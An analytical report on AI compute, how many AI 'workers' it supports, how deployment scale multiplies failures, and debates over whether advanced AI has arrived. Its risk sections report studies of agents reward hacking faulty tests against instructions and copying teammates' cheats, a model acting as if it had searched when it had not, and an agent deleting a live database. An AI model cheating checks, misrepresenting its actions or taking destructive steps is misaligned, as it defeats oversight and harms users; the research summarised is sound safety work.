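Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects about fourfold growth in 2026, partly because outside analysts forecast that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. That would give it about 7 million H100 equivalents.

The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculation, which extends Epoch's October 2025 estimate to these larger fleets. Epoch reported that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and running models, and the calculation assumes the same split for 2026. It also assumes that each chip still produces as many tokens as in Epoch's first estimate (19 trillion tokens a day / 480,000 chips ≈ 40 million a day per chip).

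| Input or result | October 2025, Epoch AI | End of 2025, new calculation | End of 2026, new calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips (H100 equivalents) | 1.1 million | 1.74 million | 7.0 million (projected) |
| Share running models for users | 44% | 50% | 50% (assumed) |
| Chips running models for users | 480,000 | 870,000 | 3.5 million |
| Tokens per chip per day | 40 million | 40 million (assumed) | 40 million (assumed) |
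| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 34 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million | 140 million | 580 million |
| Workers at 0.8–8 million tokens a day | 2.4–24 million | 4.3–43 million | 17–170 million |
| Epoch's combined median, scaled by chips | 7 million | 13 million | 51 million |

OpenAI could supply about 50 million digital workers by the end of 2026 if its newer models do as much work per token as GPT-5 did. Scaling Epoch's interval the same way gives a range of about 3 million to 2 billion. The true uncertainty is wider because the projection adds assumptions.

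The weakest assumption is probably the 40 million tokens per chip. A chip slows down when each request comes with a lot of text, because it has to store numbers representing that text in memory and read them for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled a set of chips running an open model similar to Kimi K2.6 in late 2025, and found that they could serve between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests. Agents working on long tasks would be towards the bottom of this fortyfold range.

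Actual traffic figures are a useful check, though none covers all of OpenAI's use in 2026. Google's API was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That works out at 46 trillion a day:

46 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 190 million digital workers

46 trillion / 8 million to 46 trillion / 800,000 ≈ 6 million to 58 million digital workers

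These figures leave out Google's consumer apps, so 140 trillion tokens a day for all of OpenAI's products is at least believable.

### Why more tokens may not mean more workers

Token volumes have recently grown much faster than chips. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, a 46-fold rise, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents' share of the traffic rose from 19% to 79%, so their token volume grew about 190-fold, while all other traffic grew 12-fold.

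OpenRouter's customers didn't get 46 times as much work done. Agents call a model many times during one task and may re-read their own work dozens or hundreds of times. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, writes 1,000 tokens at each step, and re-reads everything it has written so far before the next one. It writes 50,000 tokens and reads 1,225,000:

1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 1,225,000

At 240,000 tokens per human workday, the agent has done more than five days' work if we count everything it reads and writes, but about a fifth of a day's if we count only what it writes. Neither total is a good guide to the computing power used, because re-reading takes less than writing when the company can reuse the stored numbers, as it often can. Google's API figure has the same problem if it includes tokens the models read.

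The heaviest users show how misleading this measure can be. OpenAI's top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*). At 240,000 tokens per working day, that is equivalent to a staff of about 14,000, while the estimate based on METR's tasks is 400 to 4,000. Neither estimate accounts for how much of the output anyone needed.

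Heavier reasoning has a similar effect, because the extra steps use tokens that could have gone to other tasks. If newer models spent ten times as many tokens as GPT-5 on an hour's worth of human work, the 51 million digital workers would fall to about 5 million, though these might be able to finish jobs that GPT-5 couldn't, however many tokens it used.

### From one company to the world

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the AI chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei by the end of 2025 were equal to about 20 million H100s. Not all of these chips were running, because data centres need time to install them. A three-month delay would put the working total at about 16 million H100 equivalents, and a six-month delay at about 12 million.

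OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the working chips. The medians in Epoch AI's table for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. If every chip supported as many workers as in Epoch's October 2025 estimate (7 million / 480,000 ≈ 15), the total for the end of 2025 would depend on whose chips counted:

- OpenAI's chips for running models (870,000): 13 million digital workers
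- The five labs' chips, with half running models (3.1 million): 45 million
- Every working AI chip in the world (16 million): 230 million

The world total is 18 times OpenAI's, assuming the same model and the same patterns of use. But it isn't a realistic estimate of AI labour in 2025, because those chips were needed for other tasks. Many were used to select the posts and advertisements people see on social media, and others to generate images or run models for biology and robotics. The labs also needed chips for research. OpenAI could have doubled its digital workers by using all its chips to run models, but it would have had to stop training new models.

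The world figure is more relevant to a model whose weights are public, since anyone with suitable chips could run it. It would also matter if one company earned so much from its AI that it could outbid everyone else for computing power. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and a count for those companies would then be close to the world count.

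### Forecasts for future systems

Forecasts for later years differ in which chips they include and what they treat as one copy. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gave a much smaller estimate for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Shiller used two methods to forecast the number of "digital minds".

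| Forecast | Date | Computing power counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, in Planned Obsolescence | When GPT-6 is trained | The chips that trained it | Tens of millions of tasks at once |
| Karnofsky | First human-level AI | The compute that trained it | Several hundred million copies for a year |
| Dean | Late 2027 | 6% of one company's chips | 600,000 very fast copies |
| Shiller, by use | 2030 | None (based on demand) | 4.8 million digital minds (median) |
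| Shiller, by chips | 2030 | 0.01% of the world's AI compute | 44 million digital minds |

Karnofsky's result follows if, for example, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 320 million

If training had taken 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once. Davidson's figure for GPT-6 is lower mostly because each copy would need 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times as much as in this example. Training would also take less compute, at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or about a third of the 10³⁰ used here.

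The compute each copy needs can change the estimate even more. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, several thousand times GPT-4's training compute, over 100 days. Its chips then deliver 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per second. Each copy works at ten tokens a second, except in the brain row.

| Assumption about the cost of a copy | FLOP per second per copy | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in step with training compute | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ | 350,000 |
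| Each copy costs as much as a human brain | 10¹⁵ | 23 million |
| The model follows the Chinchilla rule | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ | 28 million |
| Cost per token stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 10¹³ | 2.3 billion |

GPT-5's low cost per token supports the last row over the first. But if each copy needed 100 times as many tokens to do a person's work, the 2.3 billion copies would do the work of only 23 million people. A forecaster who assumes cheap tokens should also say how many tokens a task will take.

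### Copies, speed and rival uses in AI 2027

Dean expects the leading AI company to have about 15 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 but to use only 6% of them to run AI researchers. Experiments would take 35%, generating training data 22%, training 20%, and serving customers 13%. Dean reasons that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so beyond a certain point extra researchers would only wait for experiments to finish. The forecast of 600,000 copies is low mainly because so few of the chips run AI researchers. If the company used every chip to run copies at the same speed, it could have about 10 million (600,000 / 0.06).

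The copies are also very fast. Dean's detailed table has 300,000 of them in early 2027, each producing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 by the end of the year, each producing 430. (The summary gives about 1 million for the end of the year, which doesn't match the table.) At Davidson's ten tokens a second, the same output would come from 26 million copies:

600,000 × 430 / 10 ≈ 26 million

A company can make each copy faster by running fewer of them. Dean gives an example with a model of 10 trillion parameters and 1,000 specialised chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory. On each chip, the weights take up 5 terabytes, and about 11 are left for the data stored for the copies' tasks. If each task has 20,000 tokens of text, a chip has room for 440 copies, so all the chips together can run 440,000, each producing 45 tokens a second. If the company instead spread each set of weights over ten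 chips and ran only 1,000 copies, each would produce 1,350 tokens a second. That is 30 times as fast, but the copies together would produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. Longer tasks also reduce the number of copies, since a chip would have room for only 44 if each task had 200,000 tokens.

Dean's forecast of the number of chips has held up so far. Dean predicted the world would have 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates that companies had sold 20 million by then. This doesn't test the forecast of the number of copies, which also depends on how capable the models become and what their owner does with them.

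### Shiller's two methods

Shiller's first method estimates the number of digital minds from potential demand. For each possible use, such as virtual friends, assistants, robots and game characters, it estimates when a good product will appear, how many potential customers there are, and how many of them will adopt it. Adding the medians gives 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050.

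The means are much higher than the medians, at 265 million in 2030 and 12 billion in 2050, because they are strongly affected by small chances of enormous populations. Such populations could arise if, for example, companies replaced office staff with person-like AI or filled virtual worlds with simulated people. Shiller's upper figure of 2.3 billion for 2030 is the sum of the 97.5th percentiles for each use, as though every use would reach its high estimate at once.

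Most of these minds wouldn't be running at any given moment. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week, so 28 of them would need, on average, as much capacity as one copy running continuously. If all 4.8 million minds in 2030 were virtual friends, an average of about 170,000 would be running at once.

The second method starts from chips. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips could perform 6.16 × 10²³ FLOP per second in 2030. The calculation gives 0.01% of that to digital minds and takes Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, as the measure of one mind. At 100 tokens a second, the model needs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second:

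6.16 × 10²³ × 0.0001 / (1.4 × 10¹²) = 44 million

If each mind instead needs as much computing power as a human brain, the same chips support 62,000 minds, about 1/700 as many. The share of compute matters even more. Shiller considers anything from 0.001% to 10% possible, which gives between 4.4 million and 44 billion minds with the small model. The forecast of chip production makes comparatively little difference in 2030, when the most optimistic scenario has 14 times as much computing power as the most cautious one, but by 2050 it has 30,000 times as much.

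A ten-thousandth of the world's AI compute would thus support nine times as many minds as the median forecast of demand for 2030, even if they all ran continuously. Shiller concludes that computing power probably won't be the main limit on the number of minds. That seems reasonable for virtual friends, since people have limited time to talk to them. Research and programming could use far more compute, and demand from such work is already pushing up prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

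## How the number of deployed systems changes the amount of risk

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in ten million conversations, almost no user will ever see it happen. But a company that runs a billion conversations a week should expect about 100 cases a week. More use brings more failures even if the software gets no worse. How much the risk grows also depends on whether systems fail at the same time and whether one failure causes others.

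### Exposure

Let N be the number of uses and p the probability that any one of them fails:

expected failures = N × p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second formula requires the uses to fail independently, while the first works either way. For a failure that happens once in ten million uses:

| | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected failures | 0.01 | 100 |
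| Chance of at least one | About 1% | Practically 100% |

If a failure occurs once in ten million uses, a developer who tests 100,000 conversations will miss it 99 times out of 100. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a test of this size has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure if the true failure rate is about 0.003%. Finding no failures is therefore good evidence against higher rates, but a rate just below 0.003% would still produce nearly 30,000 failures in a billion uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-ten-million failure, the developer would need to test about 30 million uses.

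N has to count uses rather than systems, because a thousand apps with a million conversations in total have as many chances to fail as one app with a million conversations. Uses also differ in risk. A million extra conversations about recipes may add less danger than a hundred with someone who wants to make a nerve agent.

A new release can also change p. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models broke various rules in real ChatGPT conversations. Hateful content appeared in about 11 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5, 38 from GPT-5.1 and 18 from GPT-5.2. With the same number of users, the expected number of hateful responses would have more than tripled and then fallen by about half.

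### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at deployment from tests too small to contain any. Instead of recording only whether a response was harmful, they measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model would produce the harmful response if someone sent that query. A model that nearly always refuses a request may still comply once in 100,000 attempts. For n queries with different probabilities:

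chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer grows with the number of queries. If 100,000 people each send a query that has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it.

Much of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. But Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

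An illustrative test uses 1,000 queries. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, which gives a straight line on the scale used.

| Queries | Probability for the worst query | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer per query in this test would almost certainly see no failures. According to the forecast, though, the worst of 100,000 queries would produce a failure one time in ten.

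Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

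The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. One day of ChatGPT traffic in July 2025, about 2.6 billion messages, was 2.6 million times as large as a test of 1,000 queries. The method assumes that deployment brings the same kinds of queries as the test, but real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, though a smaller experiment that tested for useful instructions in any wording also gave accurate forecasts.

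*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a later, less encouraging test. It used real prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

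Their explanation is that a small test can miss a whole category of input. Suppose one type of attack makes up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of including at least one such attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance. If the attack works much better than anything in the test, the line fitted to the test results will be too low, even if the developer fits it carefully.

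These factors of 5 to 246 come from tests of only 44 prompts, fewer than the 900 that Jones and colleagues used. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast for 50,000, the average forecast was too high on four of five measures. The method's forecasts can therefore be too high or too low, so developers shouldn't treat them as upper limits.

Measuring a small probability by brute force takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, which needs fewer. Researchers steer a model towards harmful answers, then correct the estimate for the steering. This makes it easier to measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, but it doesn't reveal kinds of query that nobody thought to include.

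### When many products share a model

Products that run on the same model can all fail at once, for example after a bad update or a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. They might fail independently, be split evenly among three models that fail independently, or all depend on one model.

| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance of any failure | Chance that over 300 fail | Chance that all fail |
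|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent systems | 10 | 99.996% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Three models | 10 | 3% | 3% | One in a million |
| One model | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of failures is the same in every row, but the worst case is very different. A health service that could cope with 20 broken systems but not 1,000 should choose independent systems. If even one failure would be a catastrophe, sharing one model is safer, because 99 years in 100 would pass without any failure, whereas independent systems would almost certainly produce at least one every year.

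Failures don't have to coincide perfectly for this to matter. If ρ is the correlation between any two systems' failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures is:

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

For the 1,000 systems, this gives about 3 if they fail independently and about 99 if they always fail together. A correlation of just 0.1 gives about 32, ten times the figure for independent failures.

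Nearly all the products in the index by Staufer and colleagues are built on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the market for leading AI agents looks more like the table's three-model row than its independent one. The danger is somewhat lower than the table suggests, because each family contains several models and each product adds its own instructions and filters, so a jailbreak that works on one Claude-based product may fail on another.

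Different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation comes from the questions themselves, since any forecaster would fail to predict a real surprise.

Programming gives cleaner evidence, because a correct answer is always possible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. If five independent programs are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong less than 1% of the time. In the study, voting among five programs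 gave less than half the improvement it would have given with independent errors. The same paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable, so the problem may grow.

Copies of one model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of about 0.68 between agents running the same model. Ten such agents were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters:

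10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

A company that has ten copies of a model check each other's work therefore gets much less protection than the number suggests.

Shared models can also concentrate harm on particular people. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, a good applicant has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 10%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this idea, known as algorithmic monoculture, to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each employer and still leave society worse off.

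### Failures that spread between agents

A shared model gives many systems the same weakness from the start. Agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade working around the tests and required agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

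When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code and see whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

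For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no label showing whether the check had accepted it. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 of the 191. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate was 12% after the same number of rounds.

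The comparison of 44% with 2% may overstate how much a cheating neighbour affects an agent. If some networks were more prone to cheating for other reasons, their agents would have both cheated more and had more cheating neighbours. But Vaid's smaller experiments, which changed only what agents saw, leave little doubt that seeing a cheat makes these agents more likely to cheat.

Group size by itself had almost no effect on cheating. When agents saw an empty record and no message about how the check worked, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. The number of agents would therefore have been a poor predictor of cheating without information about what they could read. If all 256 agents could read each other's work, a cheat could pass between 32,640 pairs of agents, compared with 768 in Vaid's networks. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the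 possible pairs, so risk could grow faster than the number of agents if they all share one record.

A simple formula shows how spreading changes the exposure calculation. If each failure causes an average of R further failures:

expected failures = N × p / (1 − R)

The total doubles when R is 0.5 and is ten times as large when R is 0.9. When R is 1 or above, the formula no longer applies, and failures keep spreading until there are no agents left to affect or somebody intervenes. Vaid's experiments don't give a value of R for agents in ordinary use. The first cheat was usually planted, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and all the network agents ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it, even after seeing an accepted cheat.

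### Why incident records can't supply the failure rate

All these calculations need a value for p. Databases of AI incidents may seem the obvious place to find one, but the number of records they contain depends on two other unknowns:

records = uses × p × chance that a failure gets disclosed and found

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collects 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 81 of them, a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm. If agents had carried out 10 million tasks and every harm had reached the registry, the rate would be about 8 harms per million tasks. If they had carried out 10 billion tasks and only one harm in 100 had reached the registry, the rate would be about 0.8 per million. The registry would contain the same 81 records in both cases, although the second would involve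 100 times as much harm at a tenth of the rate.

Kumar and colleagues describe the registry as a sample of public disclosures rather than of deployed systems, and say that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail. The counts partly reflect who publishes. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and companies with good disclosure programmes look worse than secretive ones. The press rarely reports safeguards that work. A record can cover a single accident or a criminal campaign with many victims. These warnings are more credible because Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which gives them a commercial reason to make agents look dangerous.

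Even percentages within the registry can mislead. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about AI assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This difference isn't strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the records were made for different reasons. Most records about assistants come from researchers who found or demonstrated a weakness before it hurt anyone. Many records about autonomous agents describe accidents and attacks in real use, which people usually report because something went wrong.

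The registry is more useful for identifying kinds of failure that tests leave out. It has 92 records of agents failing with no attacker involved, including one of a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, contains only cases with an attacker.

Crash rates can be calculated for driverless cars because their total mileage is known, but AI agents have no comparable measure of use. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and US rules require the company to report crashes. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 in total. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance, based on Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. Waymo points out that more driving brings more crashes, so the total can rise while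 the rate falls.

Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result depends on some judgement. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the rate may not apply elsewhere (Quartz, 2026). The result for serious injuries is based on only about 3 crashes, against an expected 58. The cars also share the same driving software, so a bad update could affect the whole fleet on one day, even if the average rate per mile has been good.

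Chatbot developers could publish similar rates because they have records of their own traffic. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and measured how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared the predicted rates with those in actual use, and most were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. At ChatGPT's message volume in July 2025, the predicted rate would mean about 44,000 cases a day and the actual rate about 905,000.

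These rates exclude business accounts, the API and Codex, so they leave out a large share of agents' work. Outsiders have even less data. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 could replace the private records, and the estimates were within about a factor of three on average. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The public conversations are mostly short chats, with few examples of an agent using tools on a long task.

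## Whether widespread deployment shows that advanced AI is already here

Risk calculations don't settle whether advanced AI has arrived, because more use brings more failures whether the software is excellent or mediocre. People who think it has arrived point out that more than a billion people use AI, while those who disagree note that only a quarter of American firms report using it. Both figures are about right. Whether they matter depends on what "advanced" means and on what the world would look like if advanced AI existed.

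### Three meanings of "advanced AI"

In the least demanding sense, "advanced AI" means AI that does some difficult tasks as well as an expert. A program that only reads chest X-rays could qualify. A stricter sense requires generality, meaning that the AI matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. People often call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they also define AGI in other ways. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a framework by Morris and colleagues that separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do), so a system that is superb at only one thing doesn't count as general. In the third sense, which is economic, AI is advanced once it has changed what the economy produces and how people work.

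| Meaning | What would show it | What a deployment count adds |
|---|---|---|
| Task capability | One system doing a hard task well | Nothing, because one system is enough |
| Generality | Tests of a system on many unfamiliar kinds of work | A little, if the records show what people trust it to do alone |
| Economic effect | Changes in output, jobs or the way firms organise work | A necessary part, because unused AI changes nothing |

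Even for economic effect, a count of users is only partial evidence, because many people may use AI only occasionally. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 16% of everyone surveyed, used it every day.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. In this version, today's models could transform the economy even if they never improved, once people had made them reliable, connected them to existing systems and changed the regulations that block their use. He expects this to take a couple of decades. A deployment count can help to show how much of this change has happened, but not the total change that today's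 models could bring about.

### "AI is everywhere, so advanced AI is a present matter"

This argument has two premises:

1. More than a billion people use AI.
2. AI that so many people use must be advanced.

The second premise is false. Billions of people have used spam filters and pocket calculators, and neither comes close to matching skilled people across most cognitive work.

Someone could repair the argument by replacing that premise with the claim that the models behind these products match skilled people at most cognitive work. The conclusion would then follow whether the models had ten users or a billion.

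The number of users also stays the same when the technology changes. If OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with one twice as good, the product would still have about 1.2 billion weekly users the next day.

A sounder argument is that ordinary AI can do a lot of harm when it affects enough people. A crude scoring system that wrongly delays thousands of benefit payments is a reason to worry about AI now, whether or not any of it is advanced.

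### "Most firms don't use AI, so advanced AI is distant"

Only about 25% of US firms reported using AI in early November 2026. To conclude from this that advanced AI neither exists nor is close, one must assume that most firms would otherwise be using it.

The history of electricity gives little support for that assumption. Narayanan describes how factory owners gained little when they first tried to replace their steam engines with electric generators. The benefits came after they had spent about 40 years rearranging whole factories around the assembly line and changing how they trained and hired workers. Electricity's early effect on factories was therefore a poor measure of how useful it would become.

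A better version of the argument uses results instead of adoption as evidence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites an estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. It also cites a survey in which only a minority of firms reported meaningful returns from AI, a result it calls hard to reconcile with general intelligence.

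Poor returns are some evidence, but their weight depends on the cause. If a hospital avoids an AI system because the law forbids its use, that says nothing about the system's ability. If the hospital tried it and found that it failed unpredictably, that does count against it. Narayanan gives the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. It might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. In that case, its chance of getting through the same job correctly on five consecutive days would be:

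0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Most tests measure accuracy, so they can give two agents the same 70% score even if one is less reliable. Narayanan's team found that models' accuracy rose sharply over about two years of releases, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Firms' reasons for not using AI are therefore better evidence about the technology than the share of firms that don't use it.

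### "Current models already have general intelligence"

In February 2026, the journal *Nature* published an argument for generality that doesn't rely on deployment at all. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. Their case has roughly four premises:

1. General intelligence means breadth across many domains, with real depth in them, at a level comparable to a human's.
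2. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way.
3. The best language models behave as generally intelligent people do, and in some ways exceed them.
4. The things these models lack, such as a body, goals of their own or freedom from error, aren't necessary for general intelligence.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the evidence for the third premise. Chen and three colleagues set out three levels of proof: holding an adequate conversation, performing like an expert (such as winning gold at an olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields), and making revolutionary discoveries. In February they thought models had reached the first two. Another San Diego team had run a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell a machine from a person, and found that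 people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat profitability as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it, so their conclusion doesn't depend on whether AI has a billion users or disappoints firms.

Several critics dispute the second premise. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the old counterexample of an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible message. The table would pass any typed test but wouldn't be intelligent, so good answers alone can't prove intelligence. He adds that it is reasonable to consider how a machine was built when judging what its answers show.

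Behaviour alone doesn't prove that a system thinks, because a large enough table of stored answers could in principle produce the same behaviour. But no real computer could hold such a table, and a model that proves a theorem for the first time can't have looked up the proof. It is still unclear whether the model works in a way similar enough to human thought, and people disagree about how similar it has to be.

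Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that we don't need intelligence to explain language models' behaviour, because engineers already know that the models work by statistically predicting the next token. This is less convincing, because knowing that a model learned by predicting tokens doesn't explain how it solved a particular equation, just as knowing that brains consist of nerve cells doesn't explain how a student solved it. Vannacci would accept AGI only if a machine's mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour, a standard that no physical system, including a brain, seems likely to meet.

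The fourth premise also has problems. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent, but Conner finds this much too quick. Daniel Story points out that they base their definition on almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismiss tasks that need a body as a human-centred bias. This is inconsistent because the definition is itself human-centred. They could fix this by restricting the claim to work done through a screen, which would still cover most office jobs.

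Quattrociocchi and colleagues challenge the third premise. In one study they cite, language models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was, but reached their verdicts differently. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismissed AI proofs of open problems in mathematics, partly because some of those problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. That objection is now out of date, since the Riemann hypothesis was the best-known open problem in the subject, but their doubts about reliability don't depend on it.

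*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters to whether advanced AI is here, because an ordinary adult has general intelligence but couldn't match skilled lawyers, programmers and accountants at their own work. So Chen and colleagues could be right about general intelligence even if no AI yet matched skilled people across most cognitive work.

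### "Capability comes before diffusion, so counts lag"

Adopting a new AI system takes time, so a deployment count partly reflects what AI could do some time ago. For example, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that daily life changed little when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, a milestone people had discussed for decades.

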